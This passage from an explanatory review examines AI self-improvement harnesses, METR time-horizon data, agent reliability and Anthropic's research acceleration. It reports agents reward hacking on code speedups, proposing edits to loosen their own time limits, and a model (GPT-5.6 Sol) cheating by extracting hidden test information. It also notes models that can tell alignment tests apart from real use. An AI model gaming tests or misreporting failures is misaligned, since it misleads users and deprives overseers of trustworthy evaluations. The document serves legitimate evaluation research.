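| MLE-Bench (machine-learning contests, percentile) | 67.8 | 72.2 | 70.8 |
| FML-Bench (machine-learning research, improvement) | 15.0% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| WeatherBench 2 (gain in forecasting skill) | 0.262 | 0.793 | 0.404 |

The final agent clearly beat the starting agent on the first three benchmarks, but it clearly beat the human-built agent only on ALE-Bench. On MLE-Bench and FML-Bench, the two differed by about as much as chance would produce.

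On WeatherBench 2, which had only one task and three runs per agent, the final agent found nearly the same strong solution in all three runs. The starting agent and the human-built agent each found a comparable solution at most once. The rewrites seem to have made the agent more reliable on this task.

The starting agent always refined its highest-scoring solution, so nearly all its attempts descended from one draft. The final agent kept several approaches going and regularly tried a new approach on its best solution. It also replaced the full record of earlier attempts with a short summary. This made its prompts up to about 50 times shorter by the end of a run, so the same budget could cover more attempts.

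Other additions did less. One rule was supposed to stop the agent from choosing solutions that had scored well by luck, but it never changed which solution the agent chose. Another change repaired a scoring script that had failed every test case whenever one case crashed, so some of the rise in the grade may come from the repair instead of better research.

The researchers also tested for reward hacking, in which an agent raises its score without achieving the real goal. The agents had to speed up code used to train models. A case counted as reward hacking if most of the measured speedup disappeared in real training, or if the code crashed there. The rate fell from 55% to 32% of 38 cases. The human-built agent's rate was 39%, or about three cases more.

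On some tasks, a better harness can make up for a weaker model. At $20 per run on ALE-Bench, Gemini 3 Flash scored 1,858 with the final harness, while the much more expensive Claude Fable 5 scored 1,796 with the starting one. On MLE-Bench, the new harness made no clear difference to Fable 5's performance.

### What it costs to test each version

Testing a new version usually costs far more than writing it. In the Polyglot experiments by Fu and colleagues, one edit cost about $0.12 and a test on 50 exercises cost $6.00. Testing made up 98% of the cost of a fully tested version and 93% of its computing time.

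Even 50 exercises give only a rough measurement. If two versions each solve 30% of exercises, their scores on separate sets of 50 will typically differ by about 9 percentage points by chance. Each version would need about 1,900 exercises, or roughly $220 of testing at the same price, before a true difference of 3 points was twice the typical chance difference. Giving both versions the same exercises reduces the number needed. But halving the size of the improvement still quadruples that number, so testing gets more expensive as the remaining gains get smaller.

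Fu and colleagues tried to reduce this cost with a method called SIFT. A language model acts as a judge, reading the code of two versions and predicting which will do better, without running either. Each comparison costs about $0.04, and each new version goes through at most ten. The system then gives every version i a strength θᵢ that best explains the judge's choices, assuming that

probability that the judge prefers i to j = θᵢ / (θᵢ + θⱼ).

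The system uses these strengths, along with any test scores, to decide which versions to edit and test first. It also writes new versions while earlier ones are still being tested, which produced most of its speedup.

SIFT raised o3-mini's Polyglot score from 14.2% to 35.1%, and three repeat runs ended between 32.0% and 35.6%. The paper gives the cost of the search as $87 in one place and $150 in another. The best result used GPT-5.4, a stronger model than o3-mini, as the judge, so the system had outside help. The score was 31.6% with the weaker GPT-5-mini as the judge and 29.8% without a judge. The comparison with the Darwin Gödel Machine's 30.7% is also uneven, because the two systems used different models to write the edits.

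A second experiment shows that test scores can be misleading during a search. It used TerminalBench, a set of 89 tasks that an agent performs by typing commands. The search tested versions of the agent on 50 of the tasks, and the researchers later ran each of three selected agents three times on the full set.

| Agent | Score during the search | Average on the full set |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 14 of 50 | 29.2% |
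| Highest scorer, search without a judge | 19 of 50 | 29.2% |
| Highest scorer, search with a judge | 19 of 50 | 28.1% |
| The judge's favourite | 18 of 50 | 36.7% |

The highest-scoring agent from each search solved five more tasks than the starting agent during the search, but did no better on the full set. In the search with a judge, that agent's main new feature was a self-check that tested its work and let it try again, but the feature was switched off by default. The judge noticed this in the code and could not have learned it from a score.

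An agent that can edit its harness may also try to make its tests easier. Fu and colleagues saw an agent propose edits that would extend time limits or allow more retries. They blocked such edits by restricting which files the agent could change.

### Whether the gains carry over to new tasks

A search can improve an agent in general, or only on the tasks used to choose between versions. In one of Fu and colleagues' Polyglot runs, the agent's score rose by 22 points on the 50 exercises used in the search, but by only 11 on the full set.

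*SelfImprove-Bench* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used six computer games to compare three systems that change an agent without training its model. ACE keeps a growing list of advice, AHE edits the agent's instructions, tools and harness, and HyperAgents has an improver that edits the agent's code.

Each system could change its agent after every practice task. The researchers then tested the agents on increasingly unfamiliar tasks. The table counts results for the 18 combinations of system and practice game.

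| Test | Better | Same | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice tasks again | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| New tasks of the same difficulty | 16 | 0 | 2 |
| Harder tasks | 14 | 0 | 4 |
| A different game that needs the same main skill | 9 | 2 | 7 |

Most agents therefore learned something that helped with new and harder tasks in the same game. Practising one game helped much less reliably with another. All three systems improved at the game Sweepmine after practising Hero, but got worse at Hero after practising Sweepmine. Some changes were tiny, and two of the games had only five fixed test tasks each, so the counts are a rough guide.

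The eight declines on practice tasks matter for reliability because an agent can raise its average score while losing some abilities, which would hurt users who relied on them. But an agent's score can vary between attempts at the same task, so some of these declines may be due to chance.

The audit describes larger gaps between search scores and later tests. The Mendel Gödel Machine, another successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine, raised its accuracy from 50.8% to 93.2% on the 60 tasks used in its search. On new software problems, it gained only 10.0 points on SWE-bench Pro and 13.3 points on SWE-bench Multilingual. The SWE-bench Pro result is also uncertain because OpenAI estimated in July 2026 that about 30% of the benchmark's public tasks are broken.

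In a robotics experiment, the system kept accepting changes that passed its tests, but the robot never completed its target task in 123 rounds. The tests counted a reach as successful if the robot got within a set distance of the target, and the robot learned to stop exactly at that distance.

More rounds of self-improvement do not always bring further gains, including when they change a model's weights. In *ParetoRSI-Gym* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), agents chose training data for small models over five rounds, and an earlier round scored higher than the last in seven of nine configurations. In the main comparison in *Third Eye* (Dutta, Sneha and colleagues, 2026), a further round of self-training lowered average accuracy by 1.78 points.

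### Whether the improver got better

Recursive self-improvement requires the improver, the part of the system that proposes changes, to get better. Higher scores on new tasks show only that the loop's product improved.

*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* examined how often researchers test this. It searched for papers that mention recursive self-improvement in their title or abstract, and found 114 that report building and testing an improvement loop. Of these, 90 call their own system recursive self-improvement. The table shows how many of the 90 report the evidence each claim needs.

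| Claim | Evidence needed | Studies reporting it |
|---|---|---|
| The final system is better | Tests on tasks that played no part in any choice | 54 of 90 |
| The gain exceeds what the same resources could achieve otherwise | A comparison with an equal budget | 33 of 90 |
| The loop works repeatedly | At least two full runs, each with an independent test | 20 of 90 |
| Gains build up over the rounds | Independent tests of intermediate versions | 27 of the 45 that claim it |
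| The improver got better | Old and new improvers working on identical systems with equal budgets | 4 of the 26 that claim it |

These figures probably make the field's testing look more rigorous than it is. An AI assistant classified the papers, and a human then independently classified a random sample. A third reader settled their 177 disagreements and sided with the human in 174. In the sample, only 45% of the studies that call their systems recursive self-improvement had tested on held-out tasks, and 14% had independently tested repeat runs. The audit covers only papers that use that phrase, and researchers may have run experiments that they did not report. It shows that many studies lack the evidence for their claims, but it doesn't show that the loops fail.

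Independent tests need independent graders as well as new tasks. The Red Queen Gödel Machine evolved a proof-writing agent that beat a human-built agent when the scoring panel included the system's own grader. Without that grader, the two agents scored about the same, with 4.03 for the evolved agent and 4.08 for the human-built one.

A rising score cannot show that the improver got better, because the improver and the system it works on change together. The audit illustrates this with two systems, A and B, that both score zero. Any improver can raise A's score by 0.1 and B's by 0.8. If an early improver works on A and a later one on B, the later one looks eight times as good, although the two are equally good. Conversely, an improver may get better while its gains shrink, because the system is already close to the highest possible score.

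The Darwin Gödel Machine's control experiment solves only part of this problem. It compares a run in which the improver can change with a run in which it stays fixed, which shows whether changing the improver helps over a whole run. But the two runs produce different agents, so the comparison can't show that a late improver would improve the same agent more than an early one would.

A swap test can show this.

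1. Save the improver from before the loop and the improver from after it.
2. Make identical copies of one starting system, including its memory and notes.
3. Let each improver work on its own copies with the same budget, in several separate runs.
4. Test the resulting systems on tasks that neither improver has used, with a grader that neither can influence.
5. Compare the average gains, and repeat the test with other starting systems.

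If the later improver produces larger gains, the improver got better. To show that the improvement is speeding up, researchers would need to repeat the test with improvers from several points in the loop and find that the advantage grows each time.

The four studies with a matched test report mostly positive results. In MetaRSI, the original improver added 4.9 points to a system, and the updated one added 7.2 points to a copy of the same system. The later improver also did better in two other studies, although one relied partly on AI judges' scores and found no gain on two benchmarks with automatic tests. In STOP, an early system of this kind, the self-improved improver was better with GPT-4 but not with the weaker GPT-3.5 or Mixtral.

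Srikanth and colleagues ran a similar test on AIDE². In their main run, the human-built agent did all the rewriting, so they could not tell whether the new research agents were better at making improvements. They therefore took the best agent from the first half of the run and had it compete with the human-built agent at improving a copy of itself. Each agent completed three runs of 50 steps, which ended with an average grade of 0.780 for the new agent and 0.782 for the human-built one.

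The new agent got close to its final grade after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the human-built agent, but Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive. If the true difference between two improvers were as large as the typical spread between runs, an experiment would need about 16 runs of each to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The researchers considered even a few more runs too expensive.

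A system that is allowed to edit its own improver may never do so. In the main experiment by Xu and colleagues, HyperAgents could edit its improver, but none of the 915 changes that the three systems kept did this. Most were changes to the agent's instructions and memory.

A separate experiment explicitly allowed the improver to change itself, and 20% to 45% of the changes the systems kept were changes to the improver. On a game called Combat, the score of an agent running on a DeepSeek model rose from 0.751 to 1.326 when its improver could change, and to 1.207 when its improver stayed fixed, so the agent made about four fifths of the gain with a fixed improver. This was only one game, and the choice of model made a larger difference than whether the improver could change. With Claude Opus 5.5, the version with a changing improver reached only 0.941.

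## Test results over time: whether the reliability gap is closing

Controlled experiments can show that a technique works, but to learn whether successive generations of models are becoming more reliable, researchers have to give each generation the same tests. METR's time horizons are the best-known series of such results. If the reliability gap is closing, the 80% horizons should be catching up with the 50% horizons.

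### How METR fits a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where the organisation publishes its results, describes the procedure.

1. *Time people on the tasks.* METR hires professionals with about five years of experience on average, and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. Times of one hour and four hours, for example, give two hours. For some tasks it relies on estimates.
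2. *Choose a harness.* Researchers try the model on a small set of practice tasks and fix failures that have nothing to do with its ability.
3. *Run the test.* The model attempts each task in a separate, larger set six times.
4. *Look for cheating.* Software and people flag suspicious runs, and several reviewers decide whether to change their scores.
5. *Fit a curve.* The curve relates the chance of success to t, the time the task takes a person:

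 success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% horizon, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR (2026), in *Impact of modeling assumptions on time horizon results*, derives the other horizons from the same two numbers. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), so

50% horizon / 80% horizon = 4^(1/β).

The ratio is 4 if β is 1, and about 10 if β is 0.6. METR estimates h and β separately for each model, so the ratio can differ between models. But the 80% horizon is another point on the same curve, not a separate measurement, so results on very long tasks can move it.

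### The two horizons side by side

METR introduced a larger set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, in January 2026. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists these values from METR's data file as of 6 October 2026, with a 95% confidence interval for each horizon. The last column divides the 50% horizon by the 80% horizon.

| Model and release | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Interval at 50% | Interval at 80% | Ratio |
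|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Nov 2025 | 4.9 h | 49 min | 2.7–10.4 h | 21–105 min | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2, Dec 2025 | 5.9 h | 66 min | 3.3–13.6 h | 32–132 min | 5.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Feb 2026 | 12.0 h | 70 min | 5.3–60.6 h | 27–170 min | 10.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Feb 2026 | 6.4 h | 90 min | 3.9–11.6 h | 52–159 min | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.4, Mar 2026 | 5.7 h | 54 min | 3.1–12.8 h | 24–109 min | 6.3 |
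| Claude Mythos Preview, early version, Apr 2026 | 17.4 h | 3.1 h | 8.5–55.1 h | 1.6–6.7 h | 5.6 |

METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable, so it reports Mythos Preview's 50% horizon only as at least 16 hours. If the horizon were exactly 16 hours, the ratio would be 5.2.

From Claude Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview, the 50% horizon grew by a factor of 3.6 and the 80% horizon by a factor of 3.8. The difference is too small to be a clear sign that the 80% horizon is catching up. METR also describes the two trends as very similar.

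The choice of success rate can change which model looks better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro came out in the same month. Opus had almost twice Gemini's 50% horizon but a shorter 80% horizon, although the intervals overlap so much that neither difference is certain.

Even with a constant ratio, models are getting more reliable at any given task. The two horizons in the table determine each model's success curve, which puts the chance of completing a one-hour task at about 77% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 91% for Mythos Preview. The failure rate on such tasks fell by more than half in five months. A gap remains because longer tasks also came within reach, and the newer model completes those only some of the time.

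METR's older set of tasks seemed to show the gap widening. According to a forum post by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*, OpenAI's o3 had a time horizon on that set of 92 minutes at 50% success and 20 minutes at 80%, and GPT-5 had horizons of 137 and 25 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 then reached 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% but only 27 minutes at 80%. The ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon grew from 4.6 to 5.5 and then to 10.7.

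On the newer suite, Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon barely changed, but its 80% horizon rose to 49 minutes, so the ratio between the two fell to 6.0. The model was the same, but METR had changed the tasks and the software that runs them, and in March 2026 it also corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curve. Most of the apparent widening could therefore have come from changes in measurement. Comparing an old-suite ratio of 10.7 with Mythos Preview's 5.6 would make the gap seem to have halved, but the ratio hardly moved on the newer suite.

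### What the ratio measures

All six ratios in the table are higher than 3.1, the ratio that a constant failure rate would produce. The excess could come from early failures or from differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length.

METR's curve makes the ratio sensitive to small changes. Suppose a model succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks and 50% of six-hour tasks, which gives a ratio of 6. A new version does just as well on one-hour tasks but succeeds on 55% of six-hour tasks. The curve through those two points crosses 50% at 8.1 hours, so the ratio rises to 8.1. The reliability gap appears to have grown, even though the new version is at least as reliable at both task lengths.

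The correction of March 2026 shows how much the fitting can change an estimate. METR had been using a penalised regression, which adds a term that pulls the estimates away from the best fit to the data. METR first reported Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon as about 14.5 hours, and Metavert gives the corrected figure as 12.0 hours.

The curve matters even more at the success rates many users would want. With the values in the table, METR's formula would put Mythos Preview's 99% horizon at about three and a half minutes, while a constant failure rate with the same 50% horizon would put it at 15 minutes. Neither figure is a measurement. METR declines to publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more tasks, most very short, and a few faulty ones could ruin the result. If 2% of tasks were broken so that no correct solution could pass, even a perfect model would score 98% and have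 no 99% horizon. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, but it infers this from the 50% and 80% figures.

A more basic problem with reading the ratio as a reliability gap is that some failures come from a lack of capability. METR reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, close to GPT-5's 50% horizon, the model succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The mixed third, which it could do but not every time, is the reliability gap in the strict sense. The third it always failed at least partly reflects a lack of capability.

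A perfectly consistent agent would always complete tasks below a certain difficulty and never complete tasks above it. But if tasks of the same length vary in difficulty, its success rate would still decline gradually with length, so its 80% horizon would be shorter than its 50% horizon. The ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon could therefore stay near 6 even if the reliability gap disappeared.

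### Long tasks and cheating

The newest models are also close to the limit of what METR's tasks can measure. According to Metavert, only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, so solving one more of those five raises a model's success rate at that length by 20 percentage points. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) raised the number of tasks of at least eight hours from 14 to 31, but METR had measured human times for only five of the 31.

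METR calculates its intervals by repeatedly drawing random samples of task families, tasks and attempts, and refitting the curve to each one. For Claude Opus 4.6, the top of the 50% interval is more than eleven times the bottom. Intervals that wide could hide a real rise or fall in the ratio.

Cheating made the next measurement, from METR's (2026) evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, unusable. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested in the same harness, though it thinks a harness's instructions can also affect how often a model cheats.

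The model's 50% horizon depends on how METR scores those runs, and Metavert gives the three results.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | About 11.3 hours |
| Leave them out | About 71 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours |

The scores can differ so much because they depend on how researchers count cheating. Suppose a model succeeds honestly in 40 of 100 runs, fails honestly in 20 and cheats in 40. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 67% if the researchers leave those runs out, and 80% if cheating counts as success. Near the end of the suite, where the curve is shallow and there are few tasks, differences of this size can move the horizon by days.

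Leaving out the runs with cheating assumes that the model would have done as well on them as on the rest, which is doubtful if a model cheats mostly when it can't find an honest solution. Counting them as failures may underestimate capability, because the model might have solved some of those tasks if cheating had been impossible. For reliability, however, it is the natural choice, since a user who asks for working software and gets a trick that passes the tests has not received what they asked for. METR does not consider any of the three values a robust measurement.

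Cheating is also a problem for earlier results. METR's reviewers judged at least 16% of the runs counted as successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate, according to Metavert's summary of METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026. METR corrects the runs it catches before it fits the curve. Any it misses on long tasks would raise the 50% horizon more than the 80% horizon, making the ratio between them too high.

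### Success that the tests cannot judge

An automatic test can also accept honest work that isn't good enough. METR's *Notes* summarise a study of AI agents' code for the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. The study found that the software's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

A false acceptance rate this high would affect the 80% horizon more than the 50% horizon. If maintainers rejected half of the passing changes at every task length, a model that passed every test would succeed only half the time by their standard, so it could have a 50% horizon but no 80% horizon. METR's own tasks may be less affected, though METR says that agents also do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole.

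Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that such differences make even the 80% figures easy to overinterpret. He points to limitations that METR itself lists: the tasks are scored automatically, involve no other agents, rarely require careful use of a limited resource, and seldom punish a single mistake. The last matters most for reliability, because an agent that can undo an error and try again may score well on METR's tasks and still be unsafe where errors are permanent.

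METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published the new results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. These figures come from a different set of tasks, so they can't extend the table above. To see whether the ratio has changed, we would need 50% and 80% horizons for the same models on the new tasks.

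The open-ended tasks are more informative about self-checking because some of them test judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its researchers considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR had already used a set of rated arguments in September, when it evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 before its release (METR, 2026). A model that can't distinguish good arguments from bad ones will have trouble checking its own work when no program can check it.

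A higher score on a capability index does not guarantee acceptable work either. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, not even the two models with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

### Repeated runs of the same task

Running the same task several times measures reliability more directly than a time horizon does. Rabanser and colleagues did this with models released over 24 months and found only small gains in reliability. At METR's current estimate of one doubling every 129 days, the 50% time horizon would grow about fiftyfold in that time. This suggests that capability has improved much faster than reliability, but the contrast depends partly on how Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency.

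Their consistency measure, (2p − 1)², gives constant failure the same score as constant success. As an agent improves at a task, its consistency score therefore falls before it rises. The table shows two invented agents on the same ten tasks.

| | Older agent | Newer agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks it always fails | 6 | 2 |
| Tasks it completes half the time | 2 | 2 |
| Tasks it always completes | 2 | 6 |
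| Average success | 30% | 70% |
| Average consistency | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The newer agent succeeds every time on three times as many tasks as the older one, but its consistency score is the same. On the tasks each agent can do at least sometimes, the older one succeeds 75% of the time and the newer one 87.5%. So someone whose work stays the same can gain a lot even if the consistency score is flat, but a flat score is bad news for someone who keeps handing over harder work, because the number of tasks with unpredictable results has not fallen.

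Rabanser and colleagues measure more than consistency, so this example can't explain away their result. An agent that fails when someone rewords the task, or fails without warning, is unreliable even if its average success rate is rising.

The results on Li and colleagues' business tasks are more hopeful, but they cover only one moment in time. The share of tasks that Claude Opus 5 completed in all twenty attempts was 71% of its success rate in single attempts. The figure was 31% for Kimi-K3 and 21% for the much smaller Qwen3.8-27B. The stronger models had smaller gaps, and if this pattern also holds between generations, the gap on ordinary business tasks should shrink as models improve. But the three models come from different developers, who may have put different amounts of effort into consistency. Running the same test on older and newer models from one developer would give better evidence.

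### Truthful reports of failure

A system can be dependable without succeeding every time if it says when it has failed. Suppose an agent completes a share s of its tasks and admits a share r of its failures. If it never reports a success as a failure, then

share of claimed successes that are real = s / (s + (1 − s)(1 − r)).

An agent that succeeds 80% of the time and never admits a failure is right about 80% of the results it presents as finished. If it admits nine in ten failures, that rises to 97.6%. An agent that succeeds only half the time but admits nine in ten failures is right about 91%, which is still better than the 80% agent that admits none. Mythos Preview succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about three hours and 50% of the time on tasks of about 17 hours. Truthful reporting could therefore extend the range of useful work more than a large improvement in the success rate would,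 as long as the failures do no harm.

The report acts as a check on the agent's work, and the formula is the one for an imperfect check with a false acceptance rate of 1 − r. Misreporting does more damage than an ordinary error because it also misleads whoever might have corrected the error. When one agent relies on another's report, a false claim that the tests passed also becomes the starting point for the next piece of work.

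Existing evidence is reason for caution. In tests by Li and colleagues, many failures ended without any warning to the user. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating is more misleading than a missing warning, because a submission built to pass hidden tests presents a failure as a success. Neither result gives a value for r. To measure it, researchers would have to put known obstacles in an agent's way and compare its final report with what happened.

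Such tests are getting harder to trust. In a study that METR published in November 2026, Girit, Hariharan and Shor examined 19 alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, and 36 capability tests. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often by noticing that the environment looked fake. A model that recognises an honesty test may report its failures during the test but not in ordinary use.

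### Why the trend can't be credited to self-checking

Even a clear fall in the reliability gap wouldn't show what caused it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growth in time horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. That fits with self-correction driving progress. But over the same years, developers also made models larger, trained them for longer and improved their harnesses, and METR's series doesn't measure how much each change contributed.

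Neither longer horizons nor a steady ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons is evidence for or against self-correction. If an agent with a constant failure rate learns to repair four in five of its errors before they do damage, its rate of fatal errors falls to a fifth. Both horizons then become five times as long, and the ratio between them stays at 3.1. An agent that learned to make a fifth as many errors in the first place would show the same result.

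Changing the harness can change a model's score as much as moving to a new generation of models. The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark uses unfamiliar, game-like puzzles to test how efficiently a system learns new skills. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% in a second one, called Provider Adapter. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, obtained both scores on the day the model was released in September 2026.

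The difference was context management, which controls what the model can still see of its earlier work. The Provider Adapter used context-management features designed by OpenAI. The scores depend on efficiency as well as success, so they don't translate directly into failure rates, but 37 points is a very large gain with no change to the model's weights. Anyone who compared an older model in the standard harness with GPT-6 Astra in the Provider Adapter would credit the model with a gain that came partly from the harness.

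Better context management could easily be mistaken for better self-correction. In the experiments by Sinha and colleagues, deleting the record of earlier answers reduced ordinary models' errors without making them better at detecting mistakes. A harness that keeps a short, accurate summary may have a similar effect over a long task.

A rise in METR's horizons from one model to the next may also come partly from a change of harness, because METR chooses a suitable harness for each model from several, including the developers' own coding tools. This is sensible for finding out what a model can do, since a poor harness would hide its abilities.

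To isolate the effect of self-checking, researchers would have to run each new model with and without its checking step, using the same harness and budget. If the difference in reliability grew from one generation to the next, self-checking would be contributing more. This comparison is difficult for reasoning models because they do much of their checking within the reasoning they write before they answer. Cutting that reasoning short would remove some of the checking, but also some of the work of solving the task.

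## Evidence from inside AI companies and from everyday use

The fourth step in the forecasting chain is that better models speed up research on the next ones. Outsiders can hardly test this, because AI companies do much of their research with models that nobody else can use. In the autumn of 2026, METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic to test it. It concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was probably the main reason.

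### METR's study of Anthropic

The public version of the study is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which came out on 5 November. The work ran from 12 August to 29 October. It took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and included about 15 interviews with Anthropic employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data.

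In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi quotes METR's summary of the data it saw, which included test scores for unreleased models, the history of efficiency gains in training, computing power by area, headcount, spending on AI agents and internal staff surveys. Anthropic turned down a few requests.

The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared the rate at which Anthropic's scores rose before and after October 2025:

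acceleration = points gained per year since October 2025 / points gained per year before it.

The result was 1.9, so the company made about two years of earlier progress in one year. The table sets this beside other estimates.

| Estimate | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, including new unreleased ones | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's earlier figure, published with its Haiku 5.5 model | 1.7 |
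| Range across METR's alternative ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR's analysis with models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, with 1.3 or 3 plausible |

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) attributes the rise from 1.7 to 1.9 to the unreleased models. Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October, according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* There are few major models in a year of progress, so a handful of new scores can noticeably change the estimate. Outsiders can't check these scores because they can't run the models.

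The lower figure of 1.4 is harder to explain. According to Bot Mutiny, METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

The acceleration is the recent rate of progress divided by the earlier rate, so it depends as much on the earlier rate as on the recent one. If Anthropic had been progressing 25% faster before October 2025 than its scores showed, the acceleration would be about 1.5 instead of 1.9. METR lists an unusually slow start between 2023 and 2025 among the reasons its estimate could be too high.

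### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR is confident that Anthropic did not speed up by increasing its training compute faster than before. This makes the result more surprising, because METR had expected diminishing returns and the field's dependence on growing computing power to make a large acceleration difficult without a remarkable increase in something else.

METR roughly guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration at Anthropic, though it thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025. If Anthropic's pace has doubled and AI supplies 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2 times the old one, so AI multiplies it by 2/1.2, or about 1.7. With the same 80% share, AI's factor would be about 1.2 if the overall acceleration were 1.3, and about 2.1 if it were 3.

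The 80% figure is a judgement, because there is no version of Anthropic working without AI to compare against. METR ruled out faster growth in compute and found that interviews and surveys were consistent with AI doubling the pace. But better ideas, better data or more experienced staff could also contribute, and it is hard to separate these effects when a company improves in several ways at once.

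Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mostly speeds up research by assisting people rather than by contributing on its own. METR saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role. It also saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop progress within 12 months. It has little confidence in this finding because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the study.

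### What the public cannot check

METR's full report ran to about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that was not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose the removals and say whether its findings depended on the missing material, but it says the public still has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal.

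The missing evidence might not settle the matter. METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. Most of the METR staff on the project arrived at a figure of about 2, but they disagreed among themselves.

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the speedup would reveal commercial secrets and help others go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and said Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the following weeks.

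Even with the redactions, outside access exposed a difference between what Anthropic knew and what it told the public. Its August 2026 Risk Report said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR found that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but it considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

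"Not yet by a factor of 2" is technically correct for 1.97, but most readers would imagine a smaller number. METR said the public report understated the acceleration overall, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

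Benzinga (2026) reports that Anthropic also lowered its confidence in the August assessment because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate. Once a model passes nearly everything in a test, the test can no longer measure further improvement.

### What the index leaves out

METR's conclusion covers only "well-specified tasks". AECI consists largely of tasks with easily checked answers, which are also the tasks where reinforcement learning works best. METR notes that progress on vaguer work may be slower, but it also cites evidence that growth in AECI has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects.

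Like the Epoch index, AECI is also a weak measure of reliability, so a doubling in its pace doesn't show that models are becoming reliable twice as fast. METR has published both 50% and 80% horizons for six models, and the gap between the two didn't clearly narrow, although all six came out before the models that raised the Anthropic estimate.

OpenAI's version of the index doesn't show a comparable jump either. By OpenAI's count, its frontier models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, while Epoch AI estimates 14 points a year for the field since late 2024, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). OpenAI's rate is about 17% higher, but that gap can't be compared directly with Anthropic's 1.9-fold increase, because the two figures cover overlapping periods and neither is OpenAI's own earlier rate. Still, the doubling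 at Anthropic is a finding about one company.

### What the companies count

The companies also publish measurements of their own. Many are easier to collect than a rate of progress and harder to interpret.

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers added eight times as much code per day to the company's shared codebase as they had in earlier years. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity and not quality. Tom's Hardware lists other figures from the same publication, none of them audited:

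- Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged.
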